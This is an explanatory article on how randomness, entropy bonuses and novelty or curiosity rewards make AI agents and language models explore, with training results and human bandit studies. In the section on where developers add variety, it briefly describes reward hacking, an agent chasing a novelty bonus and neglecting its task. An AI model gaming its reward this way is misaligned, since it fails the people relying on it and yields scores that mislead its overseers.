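# Randomness and novelty as ways to make AI agents explore, and their risks

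## What exploration is and where randomness enters an agent

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions and observing the result of each. Exploration means trying actions or answers of uncertain value to find better ones. Exploitation means using the best option found so far. An agent with limited time has to divide its effort between the two, and many agents favour whatever has already worked. Developers encourage exploration by adding random noise, rewarding novelty, or generating varied candidates and keeping the good ones. These methods developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Developers now also use them on agents built on large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants.

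Coding agents, which read a code repository, edit its files and run its tests, are a clear example of why agents need to explore. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an agent make five separate attempts at each of 300 software issues. In all five attempts at one issue, in a Rust library called schemars, the agent made a one-line edit to a list of keywords, went back to reading files, and never ran the tests that would have shown whether the edit worked. All five attempts failed, and a sixth of the same kind would very likely have failed too. Li and colleagues then added an outside program that watched for this pattern, had the agent propose eight next actions, tried two of them briefly and continued with the better one. In the run they describe, the better action was to run the tests. With the program added, four of the five new attempts at that issue succeeded.

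Getting stuck in a loop within one run (a complete attempt, from the first input to the last action) is less common than it was. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports cycles of failing edits in under 4% of failed runs for recent models, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in earlier work. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found loops in 5.21% of about 43,000 runs by Meta's coding assistants. The rate was 2.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger model does not always loop less. Loops also waste many steps when they occur. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from about the time of GPT-5. In 15% of them, the agent mostly kept repeating the same approach after the run could no longer be recovered, and those runs accounted for 29% of all the wasted steps.

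Repetition between runs is harder to notice. In the *SWE-Trail* data, the files changed in two failed attempts at the same issue overlapped by 0.841 on average, where 1 means exactly the same files. This suggests that starting again from scratch often fails to produce a new idea. It does not prove that repetition caused the failures, since the files may have been the right ones to change.

### Policy, reward and the trade-off

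A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The task reward is the score for doing the job the designer wants done: for a coding agent, perhaps 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to raise the total reward it can expect,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the common methods, the agent acts, the reward arrives, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to above-average reward more probable and the others less so. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, spell out how a language model fits this scheme. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of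 a word), and the reward usually comes only at the end. The difficulty is that an action the policy never takes earns no reward, so the algorithm has no evidence that the action is any good.

The textbook setting for the trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and a limited number of pulls. Language models tend to do badly at such problems. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes models that settle on the best of the few actions they have tried, and others that repeat whichever action appears most often in their history, even when its reward is low. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times in a row which of two partners to delegate work to. They typically committed to one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse partner.

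More exploration does not always help, though. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave each of five models 60 noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. A model could use each measurement to test a new candidate or to re-test an old one, since a high reading might be luck. On an artificial set of candidates, three models used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on re-tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose its winner from a single reading. A simple scripted rule that used about 24% on re-tests ended with a better candidate than any of the five models. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in the group, came closer to a sensible split at 44%. On one of two real protein datasets, its average pick was slightly better than the scripted rule's, though that lead is uncertain. Newer models may be improving at this, but a developer cannot assume that a model will find the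 right balance unaided.

### How a language model picks each token

A language model does not produce a word directly. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. T is the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it concentrates them on the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

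| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 |

Temperature changes how much more likely the top token is than the others, but not the order in which the tokens rank. If the logits of the top two tokens differ by 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1 and about 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability that the model picks the top token approaches 1.

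The last column is entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, which for three options gives 1.58 bits. During reinforcement learning, a policy's entropy can drop almost to zero. Researchers call this failure entropy collapse, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes it as a premature narrowing of what the model generates.

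The random draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence. If the generator produces 0.60, the model in the table picks the first token at T = 1, because that token covers the range from 0 to 0.67. At T = 2 the first token covers only 0 to 0.51, so the model picks the second token for the same draw.

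An agent's output can contain different tokens and still often lead to the same action. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) points out that two differently worded sentences may amount to the same command, while "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word and lead to different places. The paper also notes that repeatedly asking a model for a single action tends to return the same likely one. This is an instance of mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer each time although many would be good.

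### What repeated attempts gain

The usual way to measure the benefit of variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Its standard estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen attempts are failures. With one success in five attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. The calculation assumes, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, that each attempt is an independent draw from the model.

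The schemars issue belongs to a set of 300 issues. One attempt at each solved 58.4 of them on average, and the second through fifth attempts added 13.1, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4, for a total of 88. Five attempts thus raised the share solved from about 19% to 29% and left 212 issues unsolved. If every issue had the same 19% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would solve about two thirds of them. Drawing again from the same policy helps mostly on tasks that the policy already solves some of the time.

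Making attempts independent does seem to help. *SWE-sweep* (2026) compared ten fresh attempts at finding and fixing bugs with ten successive attempts, in which each agent continued from the previous one's work. For a model called Luna at a high reasoning setting, a single attempt fixed 1.6% of the bugs, ten successive attempts fixed 3.5%, and ten fresh attempts together fixed 4.1%. The comparison covers only five repositories, and at Luna's default setting more attempts of either kind barely helped. A high pass@k also doesn't guarantee a good result for the user, who still needs a grader (a program or model that scores an agent's output) to tell which attempt succeeded.

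### Random and directed exploration

Random exploration makes choices noisier, so the agent sometimes takes an option that does not currently look best. In directed exploration, the agent seeks out the option that would be most informative. A well-known directed method for bandits, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a margin to each machine's average payout, and the agent picks the machine with the highest total. The margin is larger for machines the agent has tried less often.

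Noise can substitute fairly well for directed exploration when there are few options and trying a different one always gives the agent information. In a bandit test by Gurjar and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1 8B chose the best machine on 13% of pulls at a temperature of 1 and on 68% at 1.5, compared with 82% for the UCB algorithm. Noise helps much less when the agent has to recognise that something is worth investigating. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes command-line tasks in which the researchers left a file containing the solution where the agent could find it. The model gpt-oss-120b used the file in about 37% of its runs, and changing the temperature made almost no difference.

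People use both kinds of exploration, and psychologists separate them with an experiment called the Horizon Task. A participant plays short games with two slot machines whose average payouts differ by 4 to 30 points. The experimenters dictate the first four pulls, either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The participant then has either one free pull or six. The experimenters compare the first free pull in one-pull and six-pull games, because the participant knows equally much in both and only the number of pulls left differs. Information from that pull is useful only in six-pull games, where more pulls follow. Directed exploration is measured by how much more often participants choose the less-tried machine when six pulls remain than when one does. Random exploration is measured by the same comparison for the machine that has paid less so far, in games where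 both machines have had two pulls.

The standard model of the first free pull gives the probability of choosing machine a over machine b as

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B)/η))

Here ΔR is the difference in average payout seen so far, ΔI indicates which machine is less known, α is the bonus a person places on information, B is a bias toward the left or right, and η is decision noise. This is the temperature formula for two options, with η in place of T. Both α and η increase when people have more pulls left.

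But η also includes every pattern that the model misses, so a high value might reflect hidden rules rather than chance. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Exploration is Random*, using 169,376 games played by 1,392 people. They trained seven types of neural network, which can learn far more complicated patterns than the model can, to predict the first free pull. If the extra variability in long games had a hidden structure, the networks should have closed much of the gap in predictability between long and short games.

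The standard model, fitted to each person separately, predicted 79.9% of choices in short games and 73.7% in long ones. Networks that also had the player's identity as an input averaged 81.9% and 75.9%. Both figures were about two points higher, so the gap between short and long games stayed at about six points. Practice does not explain the gap, which was already 7.5 points in each person's first game. It was still 5.4 points with networks that carried information over from earlier games. Within the long games, choices became easier to predict as fewer pulls remained, which fits the idea that people are noisier when there is more to gain from exploring.

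The paper's title overstates its evidence. A network can find patterns only in what the experimenters recorded, and they did not record eye movements, fidgeting, attention or boredom. Luo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap does not by itself establish true randomness. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) showed people the same game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. Someone who follows a fixed rule would choose the same machine both times. Someone who picks the lower-paying machine purely by chance, with probability p, would choose differently in 2p(1−p) of the pairs, or 32% if p is 0.2. Participants fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that what people saw in the game determined at least 14% of the variability, which leaves up to 86% for chance or causes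 outside the game.

With an artificial agent there is less mystery, since the developer chooses the source of the noise and sets its level.

### Where developers add variety, and what it costs

Developers can add variety at several points:

- In training, the agent can take some actions at random, or the training objective can favour policies with higher entropy.
- The reward can include a novelty bonus, an extra payment for reaching something new, surprising or different. When the bonus depends on how badly the agent predicted what it would see, it is a curiosity bonus.
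- After training, a developer can raise the temperature at the model's output, or put random text into its input. Seed-conditioning does the latter with a model trained to expect a meaningless random prefix, so that the prefix supplies the variety.
- The model can write out a list of different options, from which a program then draws one.
- A search program can keep a whole population of different candidate solutions and build new ones from them.

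Randomness and novelty bonuses also carry risks. An agent rewarded for novelty may pursue the bonus and neglect its task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what it was meant to measure. An agent that acts partly at random is harder to predict, and passing a test once does not guarantee that it will behave the same way next time. Unless the developer has kept the random seed and other details of a run, nobody may be able to repeat it, which makes failures harder to reproduce and decisions harder to audit.

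## Random actions and entropy bonuses during training

The simplest way to make an agent explore while it learns is to have it act at random some of the time. Under epsilon-greedy choice, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it picks the highest-valued action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Developers often start with ε close to 1, when the estimates are still useless, and lower it as training proceeds. One weakness of this rule is that the agent tries an action that looks slightly worse than the best as often as one that looks disastrous.

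Temperature-based choice avoids this by applying the temperature formula to the estimated values, so that actions with lower estimates are less likely to be chosen. A language model explores in a similar way during training by sampling its tokens, usually at a temperature of 1. In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang and colleagues call this the most basic form of exploration and warn that it produces little deep exploration.

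### Why random steps fail on long tasks

Both rules make a new random draw at every step. In a corridor with 20 junctions, each with one correct exit out of two, and a reward only at the far end, an agent choosing at random gets all 20 right once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. An agent that has come to prefer the wrong exits, with ε = 0.1, takes the correct exit 5% of the time, so it gets all 20 right about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Random steps also cancel each other out. An agent that moves left or right at random along an open corridor needs 400 steps on average to get 20 steps from where it started.

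Another method adds the noise to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. At the start of each run (an "episode" in reinforcement learning), the training program draws a set of random numbers ξ and changes the weights from w to w + σξ, where σ sets the size of the noise. It keeps the same noise until the run ends. Within a run, the agent therefore makes the same choice whenever it meets the same situation, and it tends to treat similar situations alike because the same weights process them.

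Suppose the correct exit is always the right-hand one. A single disturbance that biases the network toward the right-hand exit can then get the agent through all 20 junctions, and perhaps half of all disturbances have that bias. The agent reaches the reward within a few attempts and can start learning from it. If the correct exits follow no such pattern, the chance of success falls back to about one in a million.

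### The entropy bonus

Developers can also change the training objective so that the policy itself stays varied. The entropy-regularised objective is

J = E[R] + βH

where E[R] is the expected reward, H is the policy's entropy and β sets how much the entropy counts. For a single choice, the policy that maximises J has a familiar form. It is the temperature formula with rewards in place of scores and β in place of T, provided H uses natural logarithms. With two answers worth 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1. Without the bonus, the best policy would always give the better answer.

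The entropy bonus is standard in classical reinforcement learning. For language models the evidence is mixed, and the survey by Yang and colleagues cites strong results both with and without it. Researchers keep trying it because ordinary training removes so much of a language model's entropy.

### How training drives entropy down

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, and a grader marks each one right or wrong. To calculate an answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage.

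Training of this kind favours whatever the model already does often. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that in a simplified policy an option's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 30% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Both methods always work, so both have an advantage of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). A's score rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's in proportion to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so A's lead over B grows although A is no better. The model then uses A more often, which widens the lead again at the next update, and this continues until the wrong answers are gone.

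The general result, for a learning rate η, is

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

where π(a) is the probability of action a, A(a) is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities rise and fall together. Entropy falls when the likely tokens are the good ones. It rises when a rare token turns out to be good. A pretrained model's favourite tokens are usually sound, so the covariance stays positive and entropy keeps falling. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a tiny share of tokens accounted for much of the effect: the top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

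The fall is also fast. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the entropy lost and 76% of the accuracy gained. Across these experiments, accuracy R on test problems followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. Since exp(0) = 1, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy runs out. Take a = 0.1 and b = 0.6 as an illustration. Accuracy is 33% at H = 1, 49% at H = 0.1 and 50% at H = 0, so by the time entropy is down to 0.1 there is only one point left to gain.

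Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 updates and used it to predict the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over the next 200, with an average error of about one percentage point. Switching between three training algorithms did not change the curve. But the curve describes training with no attempt to control entropy, and they note that other researchers saw different patterns with other models and data. It also doesn't show whether the loss of entropy causes the plateau.

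### Why a uniform bonus breaks on long outputs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports entropy collapse in an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, that answered questions using a search tool. In the agent's first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Its attempts at a given question became nearly identical and earned nearly identical rewards, so their advantages shrank towards zero and learning stalled. The training run did not crash, and continuing it made the problem worse.

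Verma added an entropy bonus in the second and third versions. A small bonus did not stop the collapse, and a large one turned the output into incoherent noise. No constant bonus worked throughout training, because the downward pressure on entropy changes. Cui and colleagues similarly found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely changed the entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept the entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with other methods.

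Length explains much of this, because a uniform bonus applies to every token and a long answer gives the model thousands of chances to go wrong. Suppose the bonus leaves a 0.001 chance per token of leaving the sensible path. The chance of leaving it at least once is about 5% over 50 tokens and about 99% over 5,000 tokens (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A model can sometimes recover from an odd token, so the chance of a wrong answer is not the same figure, but every later token is generated from text that includes the mistake.

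A large vocabulary adds to the problem. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million at each step. The entropy bonus contains a factor of 1 + log π(a), which is about 40 times larger in magnitude for a token at one in a million than for a token at one half. Hu and colleagues argue that the bonus therefore mostly pushes the model towards tokens that make no sense, and that this pressure grows with the length of the answer. This overstates the effect on any single token, since a very unlikely token's probability also changes very little in an update. They accept that their calculation shows where the bonus pushes, and that the actual change in the model also depends on other things.

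Their alternative resembles noise that is held fixed for a whole run. During training, half of the 16 answers to each problem follow a prompt with an extra line giving a random seed, a number from a range such as 1 to 10. The objective rewards variety among the answers without a seed and confidence in the answers with one. A single random draw at the start can then steer the whole answer while the individual tokens stay predictable. After training, the developer drops the seed. The method hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.4% over five mathematics tests, compared with 41.2% for plain GRPO. On three other models it gained between 2.9 and 4.0 points.

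### Protecting rare tokens

Other remedies keep the same objective but change which updates the training algorithm allows. Most algorithms use clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. The usual upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability, so a token at 80% can rise to 96%, but a promising token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO, a widely used training recipe, includes "clip-higher", which raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability and leaves the lower limit unchanged. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

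Verma's fourth version used the looser limit, and its entropy still collapsed, but late enough that a short test would have missed it. The fifth version added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that calculates each token's contribution to the covariance and leaves a few of the highest-scoring tokens out of the update. Clip-Cov selected 0.02% of tokens in this agent. Entropy fluctuated, settled near 0.73 and was drifting towards 0.64 by step 750.

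Verma reports that accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750. The project's early tests used only about 36 questions, so gains of that size mean three and two more correct answers. When Verma retested on 500 questions, the scores at step 750 fell from 41.7% to 35.0% on one set and from 66.7% to 55.6% on the other. The fifth version was still the best of the five.

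It is less clear whether such methods raise accuracy in general. Cui and colleagues found solid gains from Clip-Cov and from a variant, KL-Cov, which penalises changes to high-covariance tokens instead of leaving them out. Hu and colleagues later tested both methods as baselines, as did Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. The table gives average test scores in per cent. The test sets differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

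| Model | Tested by | GRPO | Looser upper clip | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cui and colleagues | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cui and colleagues | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hu and colleagues | 41.2 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Jia and colleagues | 59.9 | 61.9 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Jia and colleagues | 19.8 | 24.0 | 23.3 | 25.1 |

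In the last three rows, the looser clip is part of the full DAPO recipe, which also makes other changes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups of researchers disagree even about whether the remedies beat plain GRPO. Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's answers ran to the length limit, and almost none contained a final result. Because nearly every answer was wrong, most updates carried no signal that could have helped the model recover.

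A more selective entropy bonus concentrates on decision points, the places in an answer where the model gives substantial probability to more than one option. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies these points by measuring the entropy among the few most likely tokens and how close the top two are in probability. Most of the bonus goes to positions that score high on both measures. A separate penalty applies only if entropy at those positions falls below a fixed fraction of its starting level.

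The test used a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on five sets of mathematics problems. When the most common of several answers to each problem was counted, the model trained with this method scored 41.6% on average, compared with 35.5% for GRPO and 38.7% for the best earlier entropy method. Its average accuracy on single answers was 32.7%, close to the earlier method's 32.4%, so the method mainly made the correct answer more likely to win the vote. Removing the penalty cut the majority-vote score to 38.8%, and spreading the bonus evenly over all positions cut it to 38.3%.

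### Whether entropy is the right target

All these remedies are based on the assumption that keeping entropy up will keep the model improving. Jia and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B three times. One run used plain GRPO for 1,000 steps. The other two added an entropy term for the first 500 steps, one to the training objective and one to the reward, then used plain GRPO for the last 500. Both additions raised entropy while they lasted, but neither led to higher final accuracy. This is evidence that low entropy isn't the cause of the plateau, though a bonus kept on throughout, or one aimed at particular tokens, might still work.

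Yu and colleagues reached a compatible result when they compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Higher entropy was not associated with higher accuracy. Under one method, entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the models still scored 61% and 71% on a standard mathematics test. They trained each model only once per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

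Their explanation is that a single entropy figure mixes several kinds of variety. For a complete answer Y that is either right or wrong,

H(Y) = H(right or wrong) + p₊H(Y | right) + p₋H(Y | wrong)

where p₊ and p₋ are the chances of a right and a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right half the time, using two methods equally often, and otherwise gives one of eight equally likely wrong answers. Its entropy is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 bits. If training removes every wrong answer and keeps both methods, entropy falls to 1 bit, and nothing of value has gone. If training removes one of the methods as well, entropy falls to zero, and the model has lost an alternative that might matter on another problem.

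In the real models, Yu and colleagues report higher entropy per token in wrong answers than in right ones under every method. Much of the drop in entropy may therefore come from fewer wrong answers. But every trained model they could assess had also lost some variety in its correct approaches. A developer who tracks only total entropy can't tell a drop in errors from a loss of useful variety.

Jia and colleagues propose reward budgeting, which gives each problem a fixed total reward of 1 and splits it equally among the correct answers. The method does not try to control entropy. If k of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets 1/k, and the algorithm subtracts the group average of 1/8 to get the advantage. The table compares the result with GRPO.

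| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO: right / wrong | Reward budgeting: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.88 / −0.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.13 / −0.13 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.02 / −0.13 |

GRPO pushes right and wrong answers apart equally hard whether the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts or in seven of eight. Reward budgeting weakens this push as problems get easier, so the same rise in success rate counts seven times as much on the harder problem as on the easier one. This reduces the pressure on the model to keep perfecting a single routine on easy problems.

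Reward budgeting raised average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points on Qwen3-8B and by 2.9 to 5.8 points on Llama3.2-3B when added to six training methods. In most cases, entropy ended up lower than without it. Some of the largest gains, of 10 points, come from tests of only 30 problems, where 10 points means three more correct answers, so the consistency across methods is more persuasive than any single figure. In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues weakened the push equally on all problems, and the model learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy. The benefit therefore seems to depend on where the push is weaker.

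### New solutions or sharper old ones

The loss of variety bears on a wider dispute about what reinforcement learning does for language models. Some researchers hold that it teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before. Others think it only sharpens the policy, so that a model more reliably finds solutions it could already find by luck. The main evidence is pass@k, because a large k shows which problems a model can solve at all.

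Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@128, as a made-up example shows. Before training, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time, so average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the model solves the second problem 92% of the time before training and 1% of the time after, so average pass@128 falls from 96% to 51%.

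*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a mathematics set, than its trained version.

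Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by accident. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that they were not new to it. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's answers did gain new ways of reasoning.

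Later work mostly supports a modest version of this view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) finds that training helps models finish answers and solve problems more reliably, but rarely lets them solve new problems. It also cites an earlier count on two mathematics tests, in which the trained model solved only 0–1% of problems that the base model could not, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines one trained model on hard competition problems and concludes that training adds a few decisions that the base model would not make.

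By contrast, *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B kept a wide lead over their base models as k increased. The lead narrowed for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test stopped at k = 16, which weakens this evidence because Yue and colleagues found that base models often needed many more attempts to catch up.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the base model can produce any solution. If a solution has a probability of one in a million, 1,024 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A training method that raised its probability to 10% would, strictly speaking, only have sharpened the policy, but for a user the model would have gained an ability. Cui and colleagues accept that a ceiling exists when entropy runs out, but they attribute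 it to the way entropy falls in language models, not to reinforcement learning itself. Most of these tests also use single answers from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Results may differ for agents that take many steps, and a measure called PASS@(k,T) extends the comparison to them.

Standard training rarely reaches new solutions because the model seldom samples them. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has a 0.08% chance of containing a success. In every other group, all the answers are wrong and their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of training problems, can overcome this limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based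 LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a possible reconciliation, in which training sharpens what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability.

Rewarding novelty can supply the missing signal, and so can moving the starting point. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes R³, a method that starts the model close to the end of a worked solution and moves the start backwards as the model improves. In the corridor with 20 junctions, the agent would begin in front of the last junction, where a random choice succeeds half the time. Once it had learned that exit, it would begin one junction earlier. If it remembered each exit after one success, it would need about 40 attempts on average to learn the whole route.

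## Rewards for curiosity and novelty

A novelty bonus gives an agent something to learn from when the task reward is zero everywhere it has been. At each step t, the training algorithm uses a combined reward,

r_t = e_t + βb_t

where e_t is the task reward, b_t is the novelty bonus and β sets how much novelty counts. Suppose the agent in the corridor with 20 junctions has reached the sixth junction once in 100 attempts. It has never reached the end, so the task reward gives the algorithm no reason to prefer that attempt to the other 99. A bonus for reaching a new place does, and each further junction then pays in its turn.

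If an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task and a bonus of 0.1 for each new place it visits, visiting ten new places gives the same reward as finishing. Most designs therefore shrink the bonus as things become familiar. They differ mainly in how they measure familiarity.

### Visit counts

The most direct way to measure novelty is to count visits. On its Nth visit to a situation, the agent receives a bonus of β/√N, so the first visit is worth β and the hundredth is worth β/10. A hundred visits to one situation bring a total of about 18.6β, while one visit to each of a hundred situations brings 100β.

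The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore tracks the agent's remaining uncertainty, much like the margin in the UCB rule for slot machines. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that earlier researchers also used a bonus proportional to 1/N, which falls to β/100 by the hundredth visit.

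Counting works only if situations recur. Two video game screens are rarely identical in every pixel, so nearly every count would stay at 1. One remedy is to use pseudo-counts, which the program derives from a statistical model. The model estimates how common each kind of screen is, and the pseudo-count depends on how that estimate changes with experience. A screen the agent has never seen can then have a count above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

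### Prediction error in a learned feature space

An agent can also treat something as new if it failed to predict it, but predicting every pixel is a poor way to measure novelty. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict each leaf's position, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching leaves that have no bearing on what it can do.

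Their method makes the predictions in a simplified description of the screen, which the agent learns as it plays:

1. An encoder network φ turns the screen s_t into a list of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess teaches the encoder to keep whatever the agent's actions change. It has no incentive to keep the leaves.
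3. A forward model takes the current features and the chosen action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}).
4. The agent receives a curiosity bonus proportional to the squared error, b_t = (η/2)‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖², where η is a scaling factor.

With only two features, if the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the outcome is (0.6, 0.2), the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the bonus is 0.125 if η is 1. The bonus falls in familiar parts of the game as the model's predictions there improve.

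Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a maze from the shooting game Doom and in Super Mario Bros. The maze had nine rooms and gave a single reward, for finding a vest. The best route to the vest from the farthest room took about 350 steps. They report that the curiosity bonus was crucial for solving the maze when the agent started far from the goal. In Super Mario Bros. the agent received no reward from the game, yet it got through a large part of the first level. It then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

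### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues replaced the prediction of the future with an arbitrary puzzle. Before training, the program creates a "target" network f with random weights and never changes it. A second network, the predictor f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output on each screen x that the agent sees. The bonus is the predictor's error,

b = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Although the target's output has no meaning, it is useful because the predictor learns to match it accurately only on screens like those it was trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, a mixture of zeros and one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training images grew.

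The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can in principle learn the output for any screen that keeps recurring. A coin flip or a television showing static may stay surprising forever to an agent that instead predicts what happens next.

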